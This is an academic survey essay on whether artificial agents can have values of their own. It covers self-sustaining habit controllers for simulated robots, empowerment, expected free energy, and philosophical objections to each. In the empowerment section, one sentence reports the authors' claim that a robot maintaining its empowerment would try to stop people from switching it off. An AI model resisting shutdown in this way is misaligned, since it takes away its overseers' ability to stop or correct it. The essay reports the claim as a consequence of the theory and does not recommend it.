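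Part of the appeal is practical. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) note in *The Problem of Meaning*, a paper mainly about modelling autonomy with the mathematics of free energy, that engineers have struggled to build agents that physically produce themselves. Building a robot whose patterns of perception and action organize themselves into a lasting network looks more feasible. Kiverstein and colleagues think such a network can ground values, norms and goals much as biological autonomy does in living things, which is a much stronger claim than that the network can last.

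The proposal also has a history within enactive theory. Varela first compared the closure of the cell with that of the nervous system. Later, in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), he, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch traced cognitive structures to recurrent patterns of perception and action, which involve the body and its surroundings as well as the nerves. This left it unclear how self-organization in the nervous system relates to self-organization in behaviour, a problem Barandiaran discussed in 2017. *Sensorimotor Life*, which he published that year with Di Paolo and Thomas Buhrmann, develops the idea of sensorimotor autonomy. *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022) defines this as an agent's capacity to sustain and regulate the structures that generate its behaviour, so a pattern that sustains itself without regulating anything would meet only half of the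 definition.

The basic structure in this theory is the habit. William James described animals as bundles of habits, but the behaviourists later reduced the idea to a correlation between a stimulus and a response. Barandiaran's 2008 thesis defines it more richly as "a self-sustaining pattern of sensorimotor coordination". Such a pattern forms when a way of dealing with the world and the mechanisms that produce it start to stabilize each other.

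### Steering by past behaviour

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, turned this definition into a controller for simulated robots. They compare it to a path across a field. People prefer to walk where the grass is short, and their walking keeps it short. If they stop, the grass grows back.

In the model, the path runs through an abstract space with one dimension, ranging from 0 to 1, for each sensor and each motor. A robot with one light sensor and one motor, for example, has a two-dimensional space. Each point represents everything the robot is sensing and doing at a given moment, and the robot moves from point to point as it behaves. The controller can directly change only the motor values, and the sensor values change because the robot moves around its environment.

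As the robot acts, the controller records its behaviour in units called nodes. Each node stores the robot's position in the space of its possible states when the controller made the node (p), the direction and speed at which its state was changing (v), and a weight (w), which starts at zero. When the robot later returns to a similar state, the nearby nodes push its motors to change as they did before.

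Two quantities determine how much influence a node has:

d = 2 / (1 + exp(1000 × r²))

ω = 2 / (1 + exp(−0.0025 × w))

The first depends on the distance r between the node and the robot's current state. It equals 1 at the node itself, drops to one half at a distance of 0.033, and is close to zero at 0.1. The second depends on the node's weight. It equals 1 for a new node, rises towards 2 as the weight increases, and falls towards 0 as the weight decreases. The controller then changes the motors according to a weighted average over all active nodes:

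change in motors = Σ [ω × d × (v + a)] / Σ [ω × d]

Only the motor components of v and a count here. The term v makes the robot repeat the recorded change, while a pulls its state towards the node. The two could work against each other, since a robot that repeats the recorded change moves past the node and the pull would drag it back. Egbert and Barandiaran therefore remove the part of the pull that lies along v:

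a = (p − x) − [(p − x) · v / |v|] × v / |v|

where x is the current state. The robot is then drawn sideways onto the old route without being slowed down along it. The 2014 article misprinted this formula. Egbert and Barandiaran (2015) gave the correct version in a *Corrigendum* and confirmed that the simulations had used it all along.

The controller adds a node whenever the total Σ [ω × d] at the current state is below 1, which means the robot is somewhere unfamiliar or somewhere it has largely forgotten. A new node cannot influence the motors for its first ten time units, because otherwise the robot's latest movements would override the influence of its older ones.

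### How often a habit has to recur

After the controller has made a node, the node's weight changes at the rate

dw/dt = −1 + 10 × d

An unvisited node loses 1 per time unit. When the robot's state coincides exactly with the node, d is 1 and the node gains 9 per time unit. A node therefore keeps its weight if d averages 0.1 over time, for example if the robot spends a tenth of its time exactly at the node. At a distance of 0.033, the robot would have to spend a fifth of its time there. Beyond about 0.054, the node loses weight even if the robot stays at that distance forever.

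Many habits are loops, however, and a robot on a loop only passes by each node. If it moves at constant speed, integrating d over one pass shows that a node's gains and losses in weight balance when the loop is about 0.68 long. Speed doesn't affect this length, because a faster robot spends less time near each node but returns sooner. On a longer loop that never comes close to itself, nodes lose weight with every lap. The habit can still survive because the controller adds new nodes along the same route as the old ones weaken.

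An unvisited node decays slowly, taking about 440 time units to lose half of its influence. Decay weakens a node only relative to others, because the formula for the motors is an average. If a robot returns to a region that nothing else has disturbed, even a badly faded node can control its motors. Decay in the 2014 model therefore makes a habit easy to replace but does not end it at a definite point.

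### What the simulated robots did

Egbert and Barandiaran's simplest robot with a sensor moved along a line with a lamp at the origin. For 20 time units, an external controller made it oscillate on one side of the lamp. They then switched to the node-based controller, and the robot kept oscillating with about the same amplitude, frequency and distance from the lamp. At time 35 they moved it back to its starting point, and it quickly resumed the oscillation. The nodes had hardly begun to fade by then, so the experiment shows that the robot can reproduce an old behaviour and return to it after being moved, but not that the behaviour sustains itself.

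The controller cannot reproduce some behaviours. For instance, a robot trained to make large oscillations for ten seconds and then small ones could not learn when to switch, because nothing it senses or does indicates when the ten seconds are up.

The next robot had two wheels and two directional light sensors, and it moved in a square arena with a lamp at the centre. Egbert and Barandiaran trained it for 100 time units in one of three behaviours: driving straight to the lamp, wiggling towards it, or avoiding it. Every 50 time units they moved the robot to a random position and gave it random motor settings. After training, the robots kept approaching or avoiding the lamp much as they had before, and those trained to wiggle still did so. The behaviours lasted longer than the nodes would have stayed effective without reinforcement. Egbert and Barandiaran regard this as their first clear example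 of a habit.

Unlike the earlier light-seeking robots, this controller had no value signal to indicate whether the robot was succeeding, and no fitness function had selected it for finding lamps. The habit of avoiding the lamp could sustain itself just as well as the habit of approaching it. Light matters to either habit only because it helps return the robot to states it has visited before.

With training, a person still chose the robot's behaviour. In the last experiment, Egbert and Barandiaran removed this influence by giving the robot 5,000 nodes generated by random walks through its sensorimotor space. They then placed it at random in the arena for a series of trials, each 100 time units long, and sorted its final movements by eye into five groups. In one group, the robot circled the lamp on a square path with rounded corners. All of this robot's habits kept it within a certain range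 of distances from the lamp, while other robots, with different random nodes, developed habits that kept them away from it.

Not every habit lasted. One robot turned in tight loops, each slightly closer to the lamp. Eventually the light was strong enough to put the robot's state among different nodes, and another behaviour took over. The looping had led the robot out of the region where looping could continue. An observer can identify this kind of failure without having wanted the robot to do anything in particular.

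### Robots that see and robots that hear

*[Re] Modeling habits as self-sustained patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Gillard, Fix and Dutech, 2022) is a replication study of the model, published with its code. Zarco and Egbert used the controller to study how early random movements bias the habits that form later. In the 2022 paper on enactive robotics, the robots differed only in their senses. "Visual" robots had two directional light sensors, and "auditory" robots had two sensors that responded to how fast they were approaching or leaving a source of sound, as the pitch of a siren does. The source circled the arena, pausing once each lap.

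Forgetting is more definite in this version because a node whose weight has fallen to zero no longer has any influence. A habit can therefore disappear completely if the robot stays away from it too long. A robot in an unfamiliar state moves at random until it finds something it can repeat.

The detailed analysis covers one visual and one auditory robot out of ten of each kind, chosen because they showed a wide variety of habits and returned to some of them after a break. Some of the others quickly settled into one behaviour and kept to it. The visual robot formed one habit about 250 time units into the run and did not perform it again until about 1,250. Enough of the nodes had survived for the habit to resume, and a few repetitions sustained them until near the end of the run.

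The visual and auditory robots both learned to circle the source, but through visibly different patterns of sensing and moving. Across 50 visual and 50 auditory runs, the distributions of motor states were more alike within each group than between the groups. This is good evidence that a robot's senses limit which habits can stabilize, even though no part of the controller contains a description of how those senses work. It's weaker evidence that each coloured pattern in the analysis is a habit in the full theoretical sense, because the patterns were identified by hand and a more detailed analysis of their closure was left for other work.

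### Establishing a norm and following one

*Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* draws the strong conclusion from these simulations that a habit has a problem of its own, because it must be performed to persist. A self-driving car that takes someone to dinner, by contrast, solves its passenger's problem. This conclusion is easier to judge if we treat where a norm comes from and whether anything acts on it as separate questions.

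The French philosopher of medicine Georges Canguilhem distinguished between establishing and following norms in living things, and *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) applies the distinction to models. An organism establishes a norm when its own organization determines what it requires, and follows the norm when its behaviour tends to meet that requirement. A coffee machine can follow a norm without establishing one, since whether it counts as broken depends on the purposes of its designer or users.

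A familiar objection to deriving norms from facts about how a thing works is David Hume's observation that statements about what is the case do not seem to entail what ought to be. Barandiaran and Egbert respond with Kant's idea that a norm can express a condition for something to exist. Their example is the rule against lying. If everybody lied all the time, linguistic communication would be impossible, so truthfulness is a norm of communication and not merely a common practice. Similarly, an organism's norms come from the conditions that make it possible. These conditions set a standard that the organism can fail to meet. They do not show that the organism ought to exist, but the argument does not need that conclusion.

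Some philosophers define proper function by evolution. For Ruth Millikan, a trait works properly when it does what natural selection favoured it for. Barandiaran and Egbert hold instead that selection favoured the trait because it already served the organism. Their view suits habits better, because a robot's newly formed habit has no evolutionary history but can still die out.

In the habit model, a habit persists only if the robot revisits certain states often enough. Egbert and Barandiaran set the rates of decay and reinforcement, so they set part of this standard, but a cell doesn't choose the reaction rates of its chemistry either. At least in the robots with random nodes, they did not decide which states the robot has to revisit. That depends on the robot's body, its environment, what it has already done, and its other habits. The model therefore plausibly represents how a norm can be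 established.

To define norm-following precisely, Barandiaran and Egbert simulated a minimal metabolism coupled to a mechanism for climbing chemical gradients. They distinguish a viable region from a precarious one, in which the system is still alive but will tend to die unless its surroundings change. They define the normative field as the change needed to return the system to the viable region. Behaviour follows the norm if its effects correlate positively with that field. Unlike a simple boundary between life and death, this account allows for an organism that is failing but can still recover.

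In the same terms, a habit is in a precarious condition when its nodes still influence the robot but are losing weight, and norm-following would be behaviour that brought the robot back to those nodes. The pull towards familiar states produces some of this behaviour, and it corrected the robot on the line after Egbert and Barandiaran had moved it. But the pull depends on the nodes' weight, so it weakens as the habit fades. A bacterium that responded this way would search less for sugar as it starved. The habits in the model can recover from being pushed off course, but they lack adaptivity in Di Paolo's sense because nothing in them detects that they are fading and counteracts it.

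### The smoker and the distance between need and satisfaction

The case for non-metabolic value rests on animals as well as robots. In *The Phenomenon of Life*, Jonas contrasted plants, which are in direct contact with the soil and air that nourish them, with animals, whose food is usually somewhere else. An animal has to perceive its food from a distance and pursue it, and desire keeps it going until it eats. As the gap between need and satisfaction grew, animals came to spend much of their lives doing things that feed them only later and indirectly.

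Habits can develop during this interval. A hungry animal must eventually eat, but its hunger does not determine which route it takes or how it searches. Once it forms habits for doing these things, those habits can acquire requirements of their own. In a standard demonstration, experimental psychologists train a rat to find water in several places and then deprive it of salt. If the rat is acting from habit, it takes the most familiar route, even though a different one leads to the saltier water its body needs.

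Di Paolo and colleagues give smoking as a human example. Smoking a cigarette makes a person more likely to smoke another in similar circumstances, and those circumstances become part of the habit. The smoker goes outside after lunch, stands with the same people and reaches into the same pocket. A broken lighter disrupts this pattern but does not harm the smoker's metabolism, which would do better without the cigarette. The lunchtime smoke can therefore go well or badly by a standard that survival does not explain.

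Many smokers want to stop, and by their own judgment, whatever keeps the habit going is bad. The example shows that a self-sustaining pattern can have a standard other than survival, but also that this standard may not belong to the person who has the habit.

### When the habit dies and the robot remains

The same difficulty arises for robots. If a robot stops performing its habits, they fade, but its wheels, sensors and controller are unharmed, and it can form new habits. Froese and Ziemke's criticism of ordinary robots, that they continue to exist whatever they do, seems to apply here.

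The 2022 paper accepts that the robot's body is not at stake, and that the same would be true of a physical robot. But the mapping from sensing to moving is at stake, because it would lose its structure if the robot stopped acting on it. This answers the objection as stated. The habit consists of the nodes in the robot's controller, the movements they produce, and the features of the body and environment that lead those movements back to the same nodes, so it can end while the robot and the nodes remain. Similarly, most of a bacterium's molecules remain when it dies, and we do not conclude that it had nothing to lose.

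But a bacterium's metabolism made many of those molecules, whereas no habit made the controller or helps to maintain it. The nodes are also fragile only because the program's equation for their weights includes a −1. If someone deleted that term, the nodes would last indefinitely in the same hardware. A cell's fragility cannot be removed this way. Egbert and Barandiaran acknowledge that their habits are dissipative only in a mathematical sense, since the model contains no thermodynamics. If a physical robot ran their program, however, its habits would be real patterns of movement that depended on repetition. This behaviour would sustain itself, though the need for repetition would still come from the program.

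A drawback of this reply is that the value belongs to the habit, not to the robot. The theory can attribute the value to the robot only if the robot's habits form a single system. The 2022 paper suggests that an "ecology" of habits can be understood as a kind of self that faces the problem of keeping the whole network alive, but it leaves this problem for further research. Egbert and Barandiaran also leave open whether one habit is enough for agency or a self-regulating network is necessary.

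The simulated habits affect one another. For example, a habit that keeps the robot away from the lamp prevents it from forming any habit that requires bright light. But a network is operationally closed only if its processes help to sustain each other, and competing for the robot's time does not meet that condition. A convincing demonstration would show that when one habit disappears, others that depended on it begin to fail, and that the robot acts to prevent this. Without that evidence, the objection still applies to the robot, even though it has been answered for the individual habit.

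### Flames, whirlpools and riverbeds

Egbert and Barandiaran compare habits to Bénard cells, the rolling currents that form in a thin layer of fluid heated from below. The currents vanish when the heat is turned off, just as habits vanish when the robot cannot perform them. The comparison explains why habits depend on their surroundings, but it also raises a problem, because if fragile self-maintenance were enough for value, events would be good or bad for convection currents, whirlpools and candle flames too.

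Habits have a history, which distinguishes them from whirlpools and flames but does not answer the objection. The shape of a whirlpool depends mostly on the current and the basin, while robots with the same body in the same arena can have quite different habits because they have behaved differently in the past. A habit can also resume after a long interruption, whereas a flame that has gone out leaves nothing to relight it. But Egbert and Barandiaran also compare their controller to a river's drainage basin, which channels the water and is gradually carved by it. Hardly anyone would say that silt is bad for the basin, even though it too has a long and detailed history.

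A better reply appeals to adaptivity. A habit that regulated the conditions of its own survival would do something that, according to Moreno and colleagues, a flame cannot. Egbert and Barandiaran allow that some habits might do this by modifying their own organization when the environment changes. They had not explored this possibility in detail by 2014, but Egbert later studied how far habits in this type of controller can count as adaptive. In the 2014 equations, a habit loses influence as it fades, when it would need more, so these habits are more like flames than the theory requires.

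Human habits seem a more promising place to look for sensorimotor autonomy, if it exists anywhere, than a robot circling a lamp. A smoker who has run out of cigarettes may think about little else and drive across town at midnight to buy some. At least for a while, the longer the habit is interrupted, the more the smoker may do to resume it. However, the craving that makes the habit adaptive occurs in a living body, so the example cannot settle whether a habit could have value without one.

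### Whether habits need a living host

The deepest objection to the proposal is that habits have value only for a creature that is already alive. On this view, smoking matters because it affects a person to whom things mattered before they started smoking. Without the person, the habit is just a process that continues or stops. This is close to the position of Andreas Weber, who seems to trace all value back to metabolism.

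Defenders of habits can reply that a habit may depend on the body for its existence without taking its standards from the body. A tapeworm dies if its host dies, but what is good for the tapeworm is not what is good for the host. Egbert and Barandiaran similarly describe organisms as the hosts of habits, which may benefit or harm them. The smoker and the salt-deprived rat support this reply. In both cases, what sustains the habit differs from what sustains the body, so we cannot work out the habit's requirements from the body's. The appeal to metabolism therefore fails as an objection to the independence of higher-level norms in living things.

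But the reply does not apply to artificial systems, because the tapeworm is alive. A critic can accept that a living creature has many standards, some of which conflict with its survival, and still hold that they count as values only because the creature has a stake in its own existence. Jonas's argument does not help either, because he describes a growing distance between need and satisfaction, and a robot that has no needs cannot have such a distance.

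The simulated robots have habits but no metabolism, and they show that a pattern of behaviour can sustain itself in something that isn't alive. Whether this makes anything good or bad, and so counts against the view that value requires a living subject, depends on the definition of value. By Di Paolo and colleagues' definition, a sufficiently closed habit has values wherever it occurs. Someone who holds the opposing view will reject the definition because it gives values to things that aren't alive, and further simulations would not change their mind.

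Barandiaran and Egbert's definition of norm-following suggests an experiment. Researchers could calculate what a robot's fading habits require at each moment and measure whether its behaviour tends to provide it. A positive result would answer the comparison with flames but not the objection about living hosts, since a critic could accept that the robot regulates its habits and still deny that they matter to it.

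## Agents driven by empowerment or expected free energy

Each habit can set its own requirements, so a robot with ten habits may have ten standards. Another approach is to give the whole agent one standard. The designer gives it a general quantity to compute from its own situation, whatever its body and surroundings, rather than a specific goal such as finding lamps. One proposed quantity, empowerment, measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. Another, expected free energy, combines getting preferred sensations with learning about the world.

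### Counting options in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treat an agent's body and surroundings as a communication channel, rather like a telephone line. The agent sends a signal by acting and receives it by sensing what happens next. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information the agent could send from its present state s:

E(s) = max I(S′; A) = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

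Here A is the action and S′ is the next sensor reading. H(S′) is the uncertainty about that reading when the action is unknown, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. The difference, I(S′; A), is the information in bits that the action carries about the reading. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent might use to choose its actions.

Suppose an agent on a square grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay where it is, and a sensor reports its exact position. Each action has a certain result, so H(S′ | A) is zero and only H(S′) counts. This uncertainty is greatest when every reachable cell is equally likely, and it then equals log₂ of the number of reachable cells. In the open there are five. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, and a blocked move has the same result as staying put, which leaves three. If walls surround the agent,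 all five actions leave it in the same place. One can also apply the formula to sequences of two actions:

| Position | Cells after one action | Empowerment | Cells after two actions | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Walled in | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

Empowerment depends on the sensor as much as on the walls. If the sensor reported only the agent's column, moving up, moving down and staying would give the same reading, and one-step empowerment in the open would fall to 1.58 bits.

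An agent that maximizes empowerment works out which reachable state has the most empowerment and goes there, rather than choosing actions with the probabilities that define the capacity. On the grid, it leaves the corner. The principle is based on the idea that living things keep their options open when they have nothing more specific to do. The formula depends only on actions and sensor readings, so it applies to any body, and Klyubin and colleagues even used it as a fitness function to evolve an agent's sensors and actuators.

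### From keeping options open to staying alive

Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, argue that empowerment can meet both of Froese and Ziemke's requirements, constitutive autonomy and adaptivity. They reason that an agent that needs energy and materials to persist can get them only if it can change its surroundings and sense the result. Once its empowerment has dropped to zero, it can do nothing to save itself, even if its internal organization is still intact. They therefore treat zero empowerment as the agent's viability boundary. They think it is a better marker than battery charge, because a switched-off robot may have a full battery but has no empowerment. They add that a robot that maintained its empowerment would try to stop people from switching it off.

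The agent must keep its organization intact to keep its empowerment above zero, and an intact organization in turn preserves its ability to do so. Maturana and Varela had described an autopoietic system as one that holds its own organization constant. Guckelsberger and Salge conclude that a system that keeps its empowerment above zero realizes organizational closure.

On their account, adaptivity needs no extra mechanism, because empowerment comes in degrees and an agent can avoid states that lead towards zero empowerment. They imagine an agent crossing a narrow bridge in the wind. It is as alive at the edge as in the middle, but a gust is more likely to blow it off from the edge, and an agent that looks ahead can detect the difference. In simulations that Guckelsberger and Polani published in 2014, agents that maximized empowerment sustained themselves under severe energy shortages.

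Guckelsberger and Salge state that their argument holds only if the agent already has a precarious existence, which maximizing empowerment does not give it. They also assume that something has already established the boundary between the agent and its world.

These are large assumptions. The agent on the grid will leave a corner for the open floor, but nothing in it would decay if it stayed in the corner forever. If someone walled it in and removed the walls a year later, it would carry on as before. Guckelsberger and Salge accept that most robots are similar, since switching one off does little damage until ordinary decay sets in.

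An agent that acts to preserve its ability to act has a goal that refers to itself. This circularity also falls short of closure in the enactive sense, which requires processes that enable one another. The agent's motors, its sensors and the program that computes its empowerment could all come from a factory and last just as long without the goal. If the same program ran in a machine whose parts depended on the machine's activity, empowerment might well help the machine last. But the machine would have something at stake because of that dependence, even if it ran a different program.

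Even in a precarious agent, empowerment does not always rise and fall with the chance of survival. If empowerment is calculated over a single action, a robot has as much of it with a minute of charge left as with an hour. A barnacle larva swims freely until it cements itself to a rock for life. It then loses most of its movements, but a larva that never settles will die, so settling seems to preserve more options in the long run. Whether settling raises or lowers empowerment therefore depends on how far ahead one looks, and also on which actions and sensor readings one counts, as the column sensor showed. A designer usually makes all these choices, so the formula can reflect the designer's standard even if it contains no goal.

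Guckelsberger and Salge suggest reducing the designer's role by arranging an environment in which self-regulating processes emerge and behave as if they were maximizing their empowerment, instead of programming an agent to compute it. This would be much closer to what Froese and Ziemke asked for. However, Guckelsberger and Salge say it is unclear whether an agent that emerged this way would maintain its own boundary.

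### Pendulums that infer and agents that choose

The second quantity comes from the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. It starts from the observation that anything that lasts keeps returning to a limited range of states. Fish are nearly always in water, for example, and a person's temperature stays within a few degrees. In this theory, a sensory state is "surprising" if it is improbable for the kind of system in question, whether or not anyone feels surprised. An organism has no practical way to calculate this improbability, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can work with free energy instead:

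F = −log P(o) + KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)]

The first term is the surprise of the sensory state o. The second measures how far the system's estimate Q of the hidden causes s is from the best estimate that o allows. The second term is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise, and a system that keeps free energy low also keeps surprise low. The system can lower free energy by improving its estimate or by acting to change what it senses. Choosing actions to lower free energy is called active inference.

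The free energy principle applies very widely. Kiverstein and colleagues describe two pendulums that hang from the same beam and start to swing in step. Each affects the other's motion through the beam, so one can treat each pendulum's state as an estimate of the other's motion, and their synchronization as a fall in free energy. Theorists have described steam-engine governors and even pebbles in similar terms. If low free energy were enough to give a system values, then pendulums, governors and pebbles would all have values.

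Kiverstein and colleagues call the pendulums' case "mere active inference". The description fits, but neither pendulum can act to change its relation to the other. Organisms can compare courses of action that extend over time and select one based on the free energy they expect it to produce. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "adaptive active inference" and think it can be used to model sensorimotor autonomy. The distinction is real, because only the second kind of system regulates its interactions with its surroundings. But a chess program also compares sequences of moves and picks the best, which makes it more like an agent without giving it anything to lose.

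### Expected free energy, term by term

A common way to write the expected free energy of a plan π is

G(π) = −E[log P(o)] − E[KL(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))]

where E is an average over what the agent expects to sense if it follows the plan. The agent favours the plan with the lowest G.

The first term contains the agent's preferences. P(o) is high for sensations the agent is set to seek and low for those it is set to avoid, so in this theory, wanting something means assigning it a high probability. A plan that is likely to bring preferred sensations has high instrumental value, which lowers G. The second term compares the agent's estimates of the world before and after an observation. The more the agent expects to learn, the higher the plan's epistemic value and the lower its G.

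A small example shows how the terms trade off. A forager has a preference of 0.9 for finding food and 0.1 for finding none. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is then 0.15 bits for finding food and 3.32 bits for finding none. The forager already knows that the patch on the left yields food on 60% of visits, so it learns nothing by going there, and G is the expected penalty, 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 3.32 = 1.42 bits. The patch on the right is either always full or always empty, and the forager considers both equally likely. The expected penalty there is 1.74 bits, but a single visit provides one bit of information by revealing which is true, so G is 0.74 bits.

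The forager therefore goes right first, although it is less likely to find food there. If the patch is empty, the expected free energy of going right again is 3.32, so the forager switches to the left. If the patch is full, that value falls to 0.15 and the forager stays. Kiverstein and colleagues emphasize this willingness to accept more uncertainty temporarily, because it keeps an agent from settling too early for a mediocre solution.

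If the two preferences are swapped, so that food has a preferred probability of 0.1, the forager still visits the right-hand patch first, because one visit still gives it one bit of information. But it now stays if the patch is empty and leaves if the patch has food. The formula applies in the same way to both foragers, and nothing in it makes the second one mistaken. It determines how an agent pursues its preferences and when it investigates, but it takes the preferences as given.

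### A simulated bacterium and its preferences

*Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020) addresses a problem that arises when an organism learns while pursuing its goals. An organism cannot model everything in its environment, so it makes sense to model only what matters for its actions. Learning while it pursues its goals lets it do this, since it will then mostly encounter what is relevant to them. But a model learned this way can converge too soon, because an agent that only does what already seems best may never find out that something else is better.

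Their simulated agent faced a version of chemotaxis, the way bacteria find food by following chemical gradients. A bacterium alternates between running (swimming forward) and tumbling (turning in a new direction). The agent chose between these two actions by their instrumental and epistemic value, and it learned their effects as it acted. It ran when it expected running to bring the sensation it preferred, a rising concentration. Otherwise, it tumbled until it had learned enough about tumbling that running became the better option again.

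Kiverstein and colleagues report that the agents managed at least some chemotaxis, running up the gradient and tumbling when they were heading down it. They also draw the stronger conclusion that the agents show adaptivity, because they use changes in their free energy over time as feedback on how well they are doing and regulate their interactions with the environment accordingly. They suggest that an artificial agent could have a norm of its own in the need to keep its expected free energy low.

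A real bacterium needs sugar because its metabolism runs on it. The simulated agent has no metabolism, so a rising concentration does nothing to keep it going. It prefers rising concentrations only because Tschantz and colleagues wrote that preference into the model. Had they reversed it, the agent would have sought out falling concentrations, and, measured by its free energy, it would have succeeded while moving away from the food. Its standard is therefore no more its own than that of the robot with the built-in value signal, although expected free energy guides action more flexibly.

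Free energy theorists hold that an organism's preferences depend on its most basic expectation, that it will continue to exist. Hunger, for instance, is a sign that blood sugar may leave the range in which the body can survive. This is plausible for an animal, which dies if it ignores such signs for long enough. For a simulated agent, an expectation of continued existence would be just another probability in the program, because the agent goes on existing whatever it expects.

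Kiverstein and colleagues argue that the free energy principle needs enactive theory to explain where meaning comes from, and that enactive theory needs the principle for its mathematics. They propose that an agent's preferences should come from its self-sustaining habits. Expected free energy would then describe how the agent acts on those preferences. They also acknowledge that most active inference models specify in advance which plans the agent can consider. In these models, the designer has already decided what is relevant to the agent.

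### Where the boundary comes from

Expected free energy might still describe the kind of organization that supplies an agent's standard, even if it cannot supply the standard itself. Kiverstein and colleagues sketch how this could work with Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates a system from its surroundings, so someone who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside. In their sketch, every process in a network has its own blanket. Process A enables process B if A's outputs keep B's inputs within the range B needs, and B enables A in the same way. A network of such processes would be operationally closed.

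Kathryn Nave objected in 2022 that this puts things in the wrong order. Organisms constantly replace their material, and their own activity determines what belongs to them. To draw a Markov blanket, one must already know which variables make up the system. The formalism can then describe how a bounded system anticipates what will happen to it, but it leaves out the metabolism that creates and maintains it. Raja and colleagues similarly argued that a cell produces its membrane, whereas the internal states of a cognitive system do not produce its Markov blanket.

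Kiverstein and colleagues reply that self-production is a case of operational closure under precarious conditions, which their sketch represents. But a steam engine and its governor also come close to fitting the sketch, though they regulate each other without maintaining each other. The sketch could represent mutual production in a system already known to have it, but it gives no reason to think that minimizing free energy would bring it about. Kiverstein and colleagues leave the formal models to future work.

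### Symmetry and history

Other critics argue that the mathematics excludes agency altogether. In 2021, Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley asked what conditions a system must meet for its average behaviour to be described as a descent in free energy. Tschantz and Buckley had helped to build the simulated bacterium. The four examined systems that obey simple linear equations with random noise, reasoning that assumptions that fail for these systems are unlikely to hold for more complicated ones.

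They found that a Markov blanket is not enough for the free energy principle to apply. The system must also have no solenoidal couplings between its inside and outside, which are associated with the tendencies that drive a system away from equilibrium. Systems that meet this requirement can interact with their environment only in a fully symmetrical way. Enactive theory requires an asymmetry in which the agent regulates the coupling, so it seems that no system the principle describes could be an agent.

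Kiverstein and colleagues give two replies. First, they argue that the separation between inside and outside holds only in the long run. Over shorter periods the two can depend on each other, and the agent could regulate this coupling. Second, they argue that a model can represent something truthfully without matching it in every respect, as idealized models in science often do. Together these replies weaken the claim that the principle cannot be applied to agents at all. But they locate the asymmetry in the periods when the model's assumptions fail, so the model does not explain it.

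The objection also has less force against the simulated bacterium than against the principle, because a program can rank plans by their expected free energy whether or not the physics of living things takes the form Friston proposed. The simulated bacterium controls when it tumbles, so it has at least a simple version of the asymmetry. But it lacks a boundary and a standard of its own.

In 2022, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer raised a different objection, that early versions of the free energy principle assumed living systems are ergodic. In an ergodic system, the proportion of time spent in a state over a long enough period equals the probability of finding the system in that state at a random moment. A system that always returns to the same steady state soon loses all trace of what disturbed it, but organisms are shaped by their past. As they develop, undergo metamorphosis and learn skills,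 they change which states are possible for them and which are dangerous. On this view, an adaptive act is such a change, because the organism leaves a course that would eventually have killed it.

Kiverstein and colleagues agree that adaptivity involves transitions of this kind, but they deny that the principle excludes them. They appeal to metastability, in which the parts of a system tend both to coordinate and to act independently, so the system moves from one temporary pattern to another. They argue that an agent needs such dynamics to balance exploration against the pursuit of its goals, and that exploring temporarily raises free energy, which gives the agent a chance to reorganize. They connect the loss of this flexibility with conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which a person is trapped in repetitive behaviour.

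Some dependence on history is compatible with expected free energy. The forager's later behaviour depends on what it found on its first visit to the right-hand patch, but its two options and its preferences are the same at the end as at the start. Metastability would let an agent move among patterns more freely and might produce new ones, but the agent would not necessarily acquire new preferences or a new way of living, which is the kind of change Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer have in mind. Kiverstein and colleagues knew of no active inference model with the required dynamics when they wrote.

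### Would meaning make any difference?

Tom Froese, who wrote the defence of free energy with Kiverstein and Kirchhoff, had earlier helped to formulate an objection that applies to every simulated agent. In *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, Froese and Taguchi (2019) ask how meaning, once it exists, could affect what an agent does, rather than where meaning comes from. A simulated agent is fully state-determined, which means that its equations and present state fix its next state. Froese and Taguchi therefore see no room for the meaning of a situation to affect what the agent does.

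One can reply that a preference makes a difference in the ordinary sense, since an agent with the opposite preference would have behaved differently. This is true even in a deterministic program, as the two foragers show. But Froese and Taguchi require the subjective to have an effect over and above that of the objective processes. Their argument depends on this requirement, which anyone who thinks that a reason can affect behaviour by being realized in physical causes will reject.

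If one does accept it, the argument also counts against organisms. Enactive theorists say that an organism's existence is its own doing. Froese and Taguchi ask how this could be so if a deterministic universe had fixed all of the organism's processes in advance. They reject determinism so that they can keep the idea that living things act. They predict that if an organism had to pass through one of two identical slits in a wall, nobody could reliably forecast its choice on each trial, however simple the organism and however much was known about it. The test would be hard to interpret, because a choice that was truly undetermined would look much like one that observers lacked the information to predict.

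Rejecting determinism doesn't separate organisms from machines either. A reviewer of the paper imagined an artificial agent that used quantum indeterminacy to make decisions but still understood nothing. Froese and Taguchi replied that indeterminacy is necessary but not sufficient for meaning to make a difference. A physical robot with noisy motors in an unpredictable world may be no more deterministic than a bacterium. The argument therefore applies most directly to simulations, and it leaves open what else an organism has that the robot lacks.

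In *Irruption Theory*, Froese (2023) extends the criticism to enactive theory itself. He argues that if value is a property of an organism's overall dynamics, then the dynamics alone explain its behaviour, and calling part of them "value" adds nothing to the explanation. He proposes three axioms: an agent's motivations make a difference to the material basis of its behaviour, nobody can measure how they do so, and the material basis does not fully determine the behaviour. He derives from these the hypothesis that the more motivated an activity is, the less its material basis determines it.

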